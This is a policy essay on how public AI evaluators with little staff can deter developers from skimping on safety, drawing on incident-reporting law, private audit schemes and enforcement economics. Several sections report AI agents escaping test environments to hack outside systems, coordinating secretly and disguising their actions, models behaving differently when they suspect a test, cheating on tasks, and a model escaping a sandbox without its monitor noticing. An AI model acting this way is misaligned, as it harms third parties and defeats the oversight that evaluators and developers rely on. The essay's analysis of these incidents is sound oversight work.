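- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
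- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised annual summaries of them.

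The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of obligations to protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines and explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

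| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California: critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code: disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning that the model was involved |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code: death | 10 days |
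| EU code: other serious harm | 15 days |

The reporting duties in both laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. In the invented example, a developer that skimped on safety work for a release would have nothing to report until something went badly wrong, so an evaluator couldn't use these reports to choose which releases to test. The evaluator could still use them to learn where safety work has failed, if developers report incidents that stopped short of disaster.

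### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

The first big test of disclosure came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and that OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July and disclosed the link the next day.

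OpenAI disclosed this quickly, but Hugging Face was already looking for the culprit. OpenAI may have expected it to find out anyway, so we can't infer much from the disclosure about what a developer would do if no victim had noticed. A breached company's records make it risky for a developer to stay silent, somewhat as Danish employers' wage reports to the tax authority make it risky for workers to hide income. OpenAI was also slower than these dates suggest. One of its teams had seen problematic behaviour in late May, but the team's warnings did not lead to an adequate response.

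Anthropic's disclosure followed on 30 July. It described three incidents in which its models, told that they had no internet access, had reached real systems during hacking exercises. A later review found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. In July Anthropic mostly blamed the test set-up, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation, but by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this.

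Transluce, an independent research laboratory, also added to the record. It found that agents had probed public data services for weaknesses in May and June, and it found signs of similar behaviour as early as March. It could link two of the three later episodes to OpenAI's agents. Both companies were relatively open, but an authority relying on their first reports would still have had incomplete information.

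Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the public record can't show how common such incidents are, because it contains only those that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Developers rarely publish how many test runs went without incident. UK AISI did so in July, when it reported that its own incidents occurred in ten of 122 runs. Without such totals, a developer that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes everything can look more dangerous than one that never searches.

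California's reporting duty seems to have played no part in the Hugging Face disclosure. Goyal, Cen and Ho write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the breach did not trigger the duty, because the law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The breach injured nobody, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation. A lawyer could dispute whether the exemption for evaluations applied, since it covers only those designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking skill. But the state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

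This narrow definition keeps minor reports from overwhelming a small office. It also leaves out the near misses from which an authority could learn most, since disasters are rare and reports of them come too late to prevent the harm. California could add unauthorised access to other people's systems to its list of reportable incidents, whether or not the model was being tested at the time.

### Should disclosure lead to an investigation?

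Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that the Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The incidents known so far also happened before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, although the reporting duty already applied.

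Critics can fairly say that this punishes candour, because a competitor whose agents did the same thing but which published nothing faces no investigation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an investigation costs a developer $30 million in lawyers, delay and lost business. If it stayed silent, it would have a one-in-ten chance of being exposed and losing $100 million, an average cost of $10 million. The developer's lawyers would advise it to keep quiet, or at least to publish less detail next time.

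If disclosure always ruled out further investigation or penalties, a developer whose agents broke into someone else's computers would pay almost nothing and have little financial reason to build better test environments. The first reports were also incomplete. Journalists and researchers can ask what else happened, and Hugging Face could examine its own systems, but the Commission can demand the developers' documents. OpenAI came forward only after its victim had announced the breach, so leniency towards it would reward a disclosure that was not fully voluntary.

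Kaplow and Shavell's model supports parts of both arguments. A firm that reports a failure should pay something, or the failure costs it too little, but it should expect to pay less than a firm that hides the same failure. Investigating the two companies is therefore defensible if the Commission also questions developers that disclosed nothing and treats prompt, complete reports much more leniently than concealment. If it questions only developers that disclose, the safest course for a developer is to publish nothing. In the invented case, reporting would become cheaper only if the chance of exposing a silent developer rose above 30%, or if concealment cost more than $300 million.

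The Commission already offers such a bargain to cartels. The first company to reveal a price-fixing agreement can escape its fine entirely, and companies that confess later can get smaller reductions. The scheme works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI developer's competitors seldom know about its safety failures, so the pressure to confess has to come from others, such as victims, testers or employees.

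### Employees and outside researchers

Employees can reveal failures that no test would find. In the invented example, an evaluator with six tests a year has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a developer that skimps. If there were also a one-in-nine chance that an employee would reveal the skimping, the overall chance of exposure would rise to one in five, the same as if the evaluator ran six more tests. A developer that expects its staff to talk also has more reason to report its failures first.

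Employees who report safety failures take a large personal risk. In May 2024 Vox reported that former OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Bommasani and colleagues list clear whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to learn more than developers choose to publish.

California's frontier AI law now protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself, and large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but may not protect a warning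 about something dangerous but legal. In late May, anyone at OpenAI would have found it hard to know whether odd behaviour in a test environment met either law's standard.

In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports. These reports help only if the office has enough people to follow up on them. A small evaluator can use a tip to decide which release to test, but tips can also be mistaken or malicious, so checking them takes some of the time they save.

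Outside researchers need a different kind of protection. A researcher who tries to get past a chatbot's safeguards may break the developer's terms of use, lose the account or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour, set in law or promised by the developer, protects people who test in good faith from these consequences. Brundage and colleagues recommend limiting safe harbours to auditors who follow established good practice and ensuring that victims can still hold someone liable. Without such conditions, criminals who use many of the same techniques could claim protection as researchers.

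A safe harbour would let evaluators run surprise tests on released models without asking permission. It would help little with testing models that only a developer's staff can use, although even those models' activity can leave traces outside the company. Transluce found the earlier probing in the records of a web-scanning service, without needing access to any developer's systems.

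## Can private evaluators supply the missing capacity?

Transluce is a private laboratory, and METR and Apollo Research already test models for developers. A small public evaluator could leave most of the testing to private organizations like these and use its own staff to check their work. In the invented example, private evaluators might test all 24 releases while the public evaluator repeats six of the tests.

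In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and each developer has to hire a private evaluator to show that it meets them. Supporters think private evaluators would keep up with the technology better than officials can. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) calls these evaluators "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can also offer higher salaries than governments can.

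An evaluator that reports too many faults risks losing its customers. Experience with factories in India shows how much damage this can do and how to limit it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, the state where extra random inspections barely improved compliance, also has private pollution auditors. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors, and the regulator hardly used the reports because it didn't believe them.

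*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' reports with the results when independent engineers repeated some of the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

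Duflo and colleagues then tried different rules for two years. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator approved the changes and took part in the study team. Of 473 plants, a lottery put 233 under the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
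- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some firms audited plants under the old rules and plants under the new ones at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't have come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

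The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. But the share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts. Honest auditors raised *d*, which only mattered to plants with a large *S*. The size of the average effect is also uncertain, because capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it by almost half.

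Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when they began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect. The changes also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win customers, even with some repeat checks. Auditors assigned by lottery could collect the fee and invent the readings if nobody checked their work.

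The published figures imply that auditors reported about 35% of violations under the old rules and about 86% under the new ones. Suppose private evaluators tested all 24 hypothetical releases but were only as reliable as auditors under the old rules. A developer that skimped would lose $14 million on average (0.35 × 0.4 × $100 million), less than the $20 million it gained. If the evaluators were as honest as auditors under the new rules, the developer would lose about $34 million on average. Testing every model could therefore fail to deter skimping if developers chose and paid the testers.

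### Paying for catches or for vigilance

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private evaluators of AI. In its model, each evaluator decides whether to be thorough. In the main example, being thorough costs one unit of money and gives the evaluator a 60% chance of catching a careless developer. A superficial evaluator avoids this cost but catches no careless developers.

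Developers compete in pairs to release a new AI capability. Skipping safety work makes a developer faster but risks a disaster. If an evaluator catches a developer skipping it, the developer has to slow to half the speed of a careful one. Developers can see how thorough their evaluator is before they decide. They can always be careful, always skip safety work, or be careful only when the evaluator is thorough.

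The government can pay evaluators a bounty for catching careless developers, or it can pay every evaluator and take the money back from any that lets a careless developer through. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme vigilant incentives. The table gives an evaluator's profit for a payment of 1.2 units, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty: thorough evaluator | Bounty: superficial evaluator | Vigilant pay: thorough evaluator | Vigilant pay: superficial evaluator |
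|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only if the evaluator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties for catching careless developers fail when developers adjust to the evaluator. Developers become careful when the evaluator is thorough, so the evaluator catches nobody and loses the money it spent on being thorough. Evaluators then learn to be superficial, and developers become careless again. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because a thorough evaluator never collects it.

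With vigilant pay, the thorough evaluator keeps its payment because its developers are careful, while the superficial one loses it. Being thorough is worthwhile if

payment > extra cost / (1 − *l*<sup>2</sup>),

where *l* is the chance that a superficial evaluator catches a careless developer. The chance is squared because an evaluator has to catch both careless developers in a pair to keep its payment. If *l* is zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of one unit. If *l* is 0.5, it has to exceed 1.33.

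Vigilant pay also requires thorough evaluators to be good enough to deter developers from carelessness. If developers stay careless, a thorough evaluator misses too many of them and does worse than a superficial one, unless the payment rises to about 2.8 units. In their main example, Bova and colleagues found that a detection rate of about 0.6 best matched developers' choices to society's interests. A much higher rate would also slow developers whose risks were worth taking. The exact rate depends on the paper's assumptions about the race. In the invented example, where the penalty is five times the gain, a detection rate of 0.2 would be enough if evaluators tested every release and reported everything they found.

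Even vigilant pay did not keep every evaluator thorough in the simulations. Once developers are careful out of habit, a superficial evaluator keeps the whole payment, so some evaluators become complacent and careless developers return. Evaluators may also be reluctant to enter a business where a single miss costs them their fee. The Gujarat scheme was gentler and paid even the least accurate auditors 35,000 rupees.

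Later game-theoretic models also include the public. Lewis-Sandy (2026), in *The Two Genie Game*, cites work on how trust develops among users, developers and regulators, then asks whether users will switch to an AI system that checks its own actions for harm. They may, but if the system's standard of harm differs from the community's, its success makes the damage hard to reverse. Public trust in an evaluator would likewise be poor evidence that it tests for the right things.

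### Who would check the private evaluators?

Vigilant pay works only if somebody finds the failures that evaluators miss, and Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs the skill to find them. The Gujarat engineers could measure the same chimney again, but repeating a test of an AI model reveals less about whether the first tester was honest, because even a good tester can easily miss a fault.

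Suppose a private evaluator tests a release on which the developer skimped, and the public evaluator then tests it too. An honest private evaluator has a 60% chance of missing the problem, and the public evaluator has a 40% chance of finding it. The chance that the public evaluator finds a problem the private one did not report is therefore 24% if the private evaluator is honest, and 40% if it never reports anything. One such finding is weak evidence of dishonesty, and six repeat tests a year would produce very few of them.

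The public evaluator could learn more from the private evaluator's records, which would show what the testers tried and how the model responded. It could also plant faults to see whether the private evaluator reports them. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2012 proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. A developer could help by submitting a version of its model with a safeguard switched off, a fault that any competent tester should notice. If the private evaluator passed this version, the public evaluator would have reason to doubt its other results.

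### Who would choose and pay them?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of assurance that private evaluators could offer. At level 1, the best of current practice, evaluators rely heavily on what the developer tells them and can vouch mainly for a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out any serious deception by the developer, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the leading companies.

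The proposal aims to protect evaluators' independence with standard contracts, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient evaluator, and with waiting periods before staff move between evaluators and developers. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002. But public companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the proposal calls for urgently exploring other ways to pay evaluators. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from greater demand for audits. The proposal still deserves consideration, but governments should get advice on the rules from people who won't also be selling the audits.

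The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, CAISI would issue the licences and could revoke them if a verifier lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Nobody could sue a verifier for losses caused by a model it had audited. This immunity might attract more verifiers, but it would remove one of their reasons to be thorough. Transformer pointed out that developers would not have to follow their verifiers' recommendations.

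The draft stalled, but Obernolte introduced some of its provisions as a separate bill in July, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, which would report to the government at least every six months. The verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risks, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This is close to vigilant pay, except that the verifier risks losing its licence rather than its fee.

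Somebody would still have to notice the failure. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes a yearly report by Congress's watchdog on whether verifiers are independent of the industry, but no routine repeat tests. Without such tests, people might learn of a failure only through an accident or a leak.

In both American proposals the developer picks its verifier. It would be easy to write a lottery into either one, and the draft Great American AI Act already lets CAISI charge developers fees, which it could use to pay the verifiers directly. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from, whereas only a handful of evaluators can test a frontier model, and some would be ineligible because they already work for the developer. Frequent rotation would also waste the knowledge testers gain from working with one company over several releases.

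### Does an evaluator need a licence?

The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly audit of whether each large developer follows its own safety plan. It would require only that the auditor be competent, that neither company have a financial interest in the other, and that the fee not depend on the result. A New York State Senate bill defines a verifier less strictly, as anyone a developer engages for the job except its own affiliates.

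A licence would keep out firms that can't do the work, and the government could revoke it if an evaluator was dishonest. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* includes licensing in its case for a competitive market in verification. But an understaffed agency could take a long time to approve the first evaluators, and a hostile administration could refuse a licence to one that embarrassed it. Gujarat's auditors had to be certified too, but many invented readings because they had little reason to fear losing the certificate. If a public evaluator has enough staff for only one of careful licensing and regular repeat checks, the checks are probably the better choice.

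It may be simpler for the government to do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. CAISI could then do much of the testing that the draft assigns to private verifiers. Without that money, private evaluators could still add capacity by hiring people who would never work for a government. They would add much less if they mainly hired testers away from the public evaluators, which would then have fewer people to check the private ones.

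## How much evaluator capacity is enough for testing to matter?

Whoever does the testing, the compliance rule gives a rough idea of how many people it takes. The rule sets the share of releases that an evaluator has to test. Multiplying that share by the number of releases gives

tests needed = releases × *g* / (*d* × *S*),

and from there

staff needed = tests needed × person-weeks per test / working weeks in a year,

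where a person-week is one person's work for one week.

Suppose a thorough test in the invented example takes 30 person-weeks and each staff member works 45 weeks a year. The twelve tests needed to deter skimping then take 360 person-weeks, or eight full-time staff. The understaffed evaluator has four, enough for only six tests.

### Many short tests or a few long ones?

Testers usually find the easiest faults first, so a test half as long should find more than half as much. Suppose a 15-week test catches 25% of shortfalls, compared with 40% for the 30-week test. The evaluator then needs to run about 19 tests a year (24 × 20 / 25), but these take only 288 person-weeks, or a year's work for 6.4 evaluators.

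Shortening the test further doesn't work. If a ten-week test catches 15% of shortfalls, a developer that skimps gains $20 million and loses an average of $15 million, even when the evaluator tests every release. No number of such tests can deter it, because *d* (0.15) is below *g* / *S* (0.2).

To minimize staffing, an evaluator should therefore consider only tests whose *d* is at least *g* / *S* and choose the one that takes the fewest person-weeks per unit of detection. The long test takes 75 (30 / 0.4), the medium one 60 and the short one 67. The table shows how the answer changes with the stakes.

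| Invented gain and sanction | 30-week tests, *d* = 0.4 | 15-week tests, *d* = 0.25 | 10-week tests, *d* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million, $100 million | 12 tests, 8 staff | 19.2 tests, 6.4 staff | Cannot deter |
| $30 million, $100 million | 18 tests, 12 staff | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| $20 million, $50 million | 24 tests, 16 staff | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| $20 million, $200 million | 6 tests, 4 staff | 9.6 tests, 3.2 staff | 16 tests, 3.6 staff |
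| $20 million, $1 billion | 1.2 tests, 0.8 staff | 1.9 tests, 0.6 staff | 3.2 tests, 0.7 staff |

The medium test uses the least evaluator capacity wherever it works, but a small drop in its detection rate can make it useless. If the true rate were 0.19, the evaluator in the top row would deter nobody even by testing everything. If the long test caught only 30% of shortfalls, the evaluator could make up for it by running 16 tests. The medium test also fails if a tighter race raises the gain to $30 million. Nobody knows *d* for a real test of a frontier model, so an evaluator that can't measure it should probably choose longer tests than the ones that come out best in these calculations.

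A tenfold sanction saves more staff than any change in the tests, but that is a legislature's decision.

### How real evaluators compare

UK AISI's record suggests that real tests take far more work. It has tested about fifteen models a year with roughly 100 staff. If a third of them worked on those tests, which is a guess, each model took about 100 person-weeks to test. Twelve such tests a year would need about 27 people, which is nearly all of the American centre's staff. The centre could not spare them all, since it also writes guidelines and works with other agencies. ABC News reported that OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

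Yearly averages also don't show busy weeks. The June 2026 executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a participating developer's new model. A test that takes 30 person-weeks would need seven people to finish in that time, so the hypothetical evaluator with eight staff could do one test at a time. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them. If a lottery had picked two of the three, the evaluator would have needed 14 people that month. It can't hire and train testers at a few weeks' notice, so it would have to test less thoroughly, ask for more time or keep spare staff.

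Capacity can also fall suddenly. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what happened after AI agents acted against real people during one of the institute's hacking tests. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, set several teams to work on security, and resumed most testing around the end of September. It now restricts the agents' internet access more tightly and monitors tests as they run. Both changes make testing safer, but live monitoring adds work to every test.

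If the invented evaluator lost eight of its 45 weeks to a similar interruption, its staff of eight could finish fewer than ten tests. *a* would then be about 0.41, below the 0.5 that deterrence requires. The evaluator would need ten people to keep *a* above 0.5 despite such a loss.

### What determines the detection rate?

More weeks of work will not always raise *d*, because a tester may lack something that time can't replace, such as access to the model's inner workings. Goyal and colleagues measured how far this access, data (the number of questions the auditor can ask the model) and compute (in their study, the size of the auditing tool) can substitute for one another. They trained small neural networks as auditors, gave them different amounts of each resource and compared the results on three tasks.

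In the simplest task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the model's internals hardly mattered. With a reasonably large auditing tool, looking inside the model cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, while asking more questions cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from enough outputs.

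In another task, auditors had to catch a developer that passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Auditors who saw only the final answers did no better than chance, no matter how many questions they asked or how large their tools were. They improved only when they could see the model's raw scores and the layers of calculation behind them.

For the last task, detecting lies by four language models, Goyal and colleagues scored auditors by how often they rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1. With 3,000 example conversations but no view inside the model, auditors averaged 0.90. With only 100 conversations and a view of a single internal layer, they averaged 0.92, and with both the layer and the 3,000 conversations they reached 0.98. Seeing more layers added almost nothing. Extra data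 could make up for the missing access in only one of the four models, which was made by Mistral.

An evaluator denied access to a model's internals can therefore sometimes compensate by testing more, but not if it suspects that the developer is faking the answers. The amount of access it requests also matters, because a developer that refuses to open the whole model might agree to reveal one layer, which gave most of the benefit in the lie-detection task.

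Auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. Even with full access and the most data, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Extra data often made them slightly worse, perhaps because they had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. A real test's *d* may likewise be high for familiar faults and close to zero for new ones.

The models in two of the tasks were tiny, and the language models were well behind the frontier. The study also doesn't show whether more computing power for the tested model would make up for missing access, the shortage UK AISI warned about.

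### Three researchers, six days, seven questions

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows how developers can limit the depth of a check. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, investigating seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI chose. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though METR stated that the report notes any cut that was important to its conclusions. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not question the main model involved.

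The three researchers spent at most 18 person-days on site, but they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had set up themselves. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised part of what it did.

The researchers managed this partly by using computing power in place of staff. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that METR called "often-unreliable". They also depended on repeat visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but only on their third visit did the researchers discover that they had misunderstood a name that appeared throughout the messages.

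The inquiry's limits matter more for judging how careful OpenAI was than for judging what the agents did. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. It therefore provided little evidence about whether OpenAI had skimped on safety work before the breach, which a check must establish to deter skimping. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would require investigators to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

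### Models that suspect a test

A model's own behaviour can lower *d* too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

The institute also asked models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most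 complicated steps.

A model's suspicion that it was being tested has already undermined at least one outside evaluation. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received early versions of that model in January 2026 and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model mentioned the possibility of being tested so often that Apollo did not think it had learned much.

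The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence telling the model that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

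*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong.

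False alarms of this kind weaken deterrence, because careful work no longer protects a developer from the sanction. If *f* is the chance that a test wrongly fails a developer that did its safety work, the compliance rule becomes

*a* × (*d* − *f*) × *S* ≥ *g*.

With *f* at 0.1, the hypothetical evaluator needs 16 long tests instead of 12, and almost 11 staff instead of 8. If models' suspicions also cut *d* from 0.4 to 0.3, it has to test all 24 releases, which takes 16 staff. If conditions were any worse, even testing every release would not be enough to deter developers.

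If a model suspects it is being tested, the damage is probably greatest for tests of how it behaves when left to itself. A team that jailbreaks a model has shown that it can be jailbroken, even if the model suspected a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators who test how a model behaves when left to itself need access to its internals, partly so that they can alter its internal activity during a test and see whether it still behaves well.

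### Can a temporary increase in staff have a lasting effect?

So far each additional test has had the same effect no matter how many developers skimp. That is true when a lottery decides which releases to test, since a release's chance of being tested doesn't depend on what other developers do. But the effect does vary when an authority can see likely violations and lacks the staff to pursue them all. Each violator's risk of punishment then falls as more developers break the rules, which encourages others to break them too.

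Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, summarises a model of this problem that he built with Beau Kilmer. The model has two stable states. Violations can stay common because the authority can punish only a few of them, or stay rare because it can punish nearly all of them. A temporary increase in staff can move the group from the first state to the second, where it may stay after the extra staff leave. The authority may then end up punishing fewer people than it did before the increase.

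To apply this to AI, suppose that tips, logs and self-reports always lead the invented evaluator to the releases on which developers skimped. It still needs a 30-week investigation to prove anything, each investigation has a 40% chance of success, and it has staff for only six. If developers skimp on all 24 releases, each release has a one-in-four chance of being investigated and the average loss is $10 million, so skimping pays. If they skimp on only six, all six are investigated and the average loss is $40 million. The tipping point is twelve releases, where the average loss equals the $20 million gain from skimping.

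With enough staff for 13 investigations, the evaluator could make skimping unprofitable even if every developer did it. It would need about nine people until developers changed their habits, and could then return to four. If it can't get the extra people, Kleiman and Kilmer suggest concentrating on part of the group until it complies, then using the freed capacity on the next part. The invented evaluator could announce that it will put eleven particular releases first. Even if developers skimped on all eleven, they would lose almost $22 million each on average, so they would do better to comply. The evaluator could then use its six investigations on the next releases, provided it would return to the first eleven at any sign of skimping. Unlike a lottery within an announced group, this method can spread to every release without more staff. *When Brute Force Fails*, a report by Kleiman to the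 US Justice Department, adds that an authority should warn the people concerned directly, because a threat they haven't heard can't change their behavior.

The weak point is the assumption that warning signs will be visible. Police can often see open drug dealing without an investigation, but skimped safety work leaves few traces outside the company. An evaluator with no leads has to choose whom to test by lottery, and then a temporary increase in testing has no lasting effect unless developers' beliefs or habits change. Results from criminal justice are also mixed. Hawaii's HOPE programme, which used swift, certain and short jail terms to enforce probation, did very well in its first randomised trial, but a later trial in four other states found no overall fall in arrests.

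Indonesia's tax reforms offer evidence on the effect of a lasting increase in staff. The government moved the largest companies in each region from ordinary tax offices to special ones with many more staff per taxpayer. In *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates*, Chatib Basri and colleagues found that tax revenue from those companies more than doubled over six years, and that the effect grew with time. This is encouraging for AI because the reform concentrated staff on a few large firms. But officials chose the companies for their size, not at random, so the researchers compared them with similar companies that stayed in ordinary offices. Some of the higher revenue also came from officials correcting returns, not from companies reporting more honestly. And because the study compared one staffing level with a much higher one, it can't show whether half the increase would have had half the effect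 or none.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

A little enforcement might be worse than none if it leads one company to leave the safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a theoretical market in which a developer makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm adapts it, say for medical advice. Both can invest in safety, and each improvement costs more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

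Suppose, with invented numbers and a fixed split of the revenue, that without any rules the developer brings the AI model to a safety level of 4 and the specialist adds 6, for a total of 10. The government then requires the specialist's product to reach 9, which it already exceeds. The developer now knows that the specialist has to reach 9 even if the developer invests nothing. By investing nothing, the developer gives up its share of the revenue from one unit of safety but saves the whole cost of its four units. In this economic model, those four units cost as much as the developer's share of the revenue from two, so it stops investing and the final product drops from 10 to 9.

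In this example, any minimum between 8 and 10 has the same effect. With a minimum below 8, the developer is better off investing as before, while one above 10 raises safety if the specialist can still make a profit. Laufer and colleagues found that rules that apply to both companies avoid the problem, and that well-chosen ones can leave both better off.

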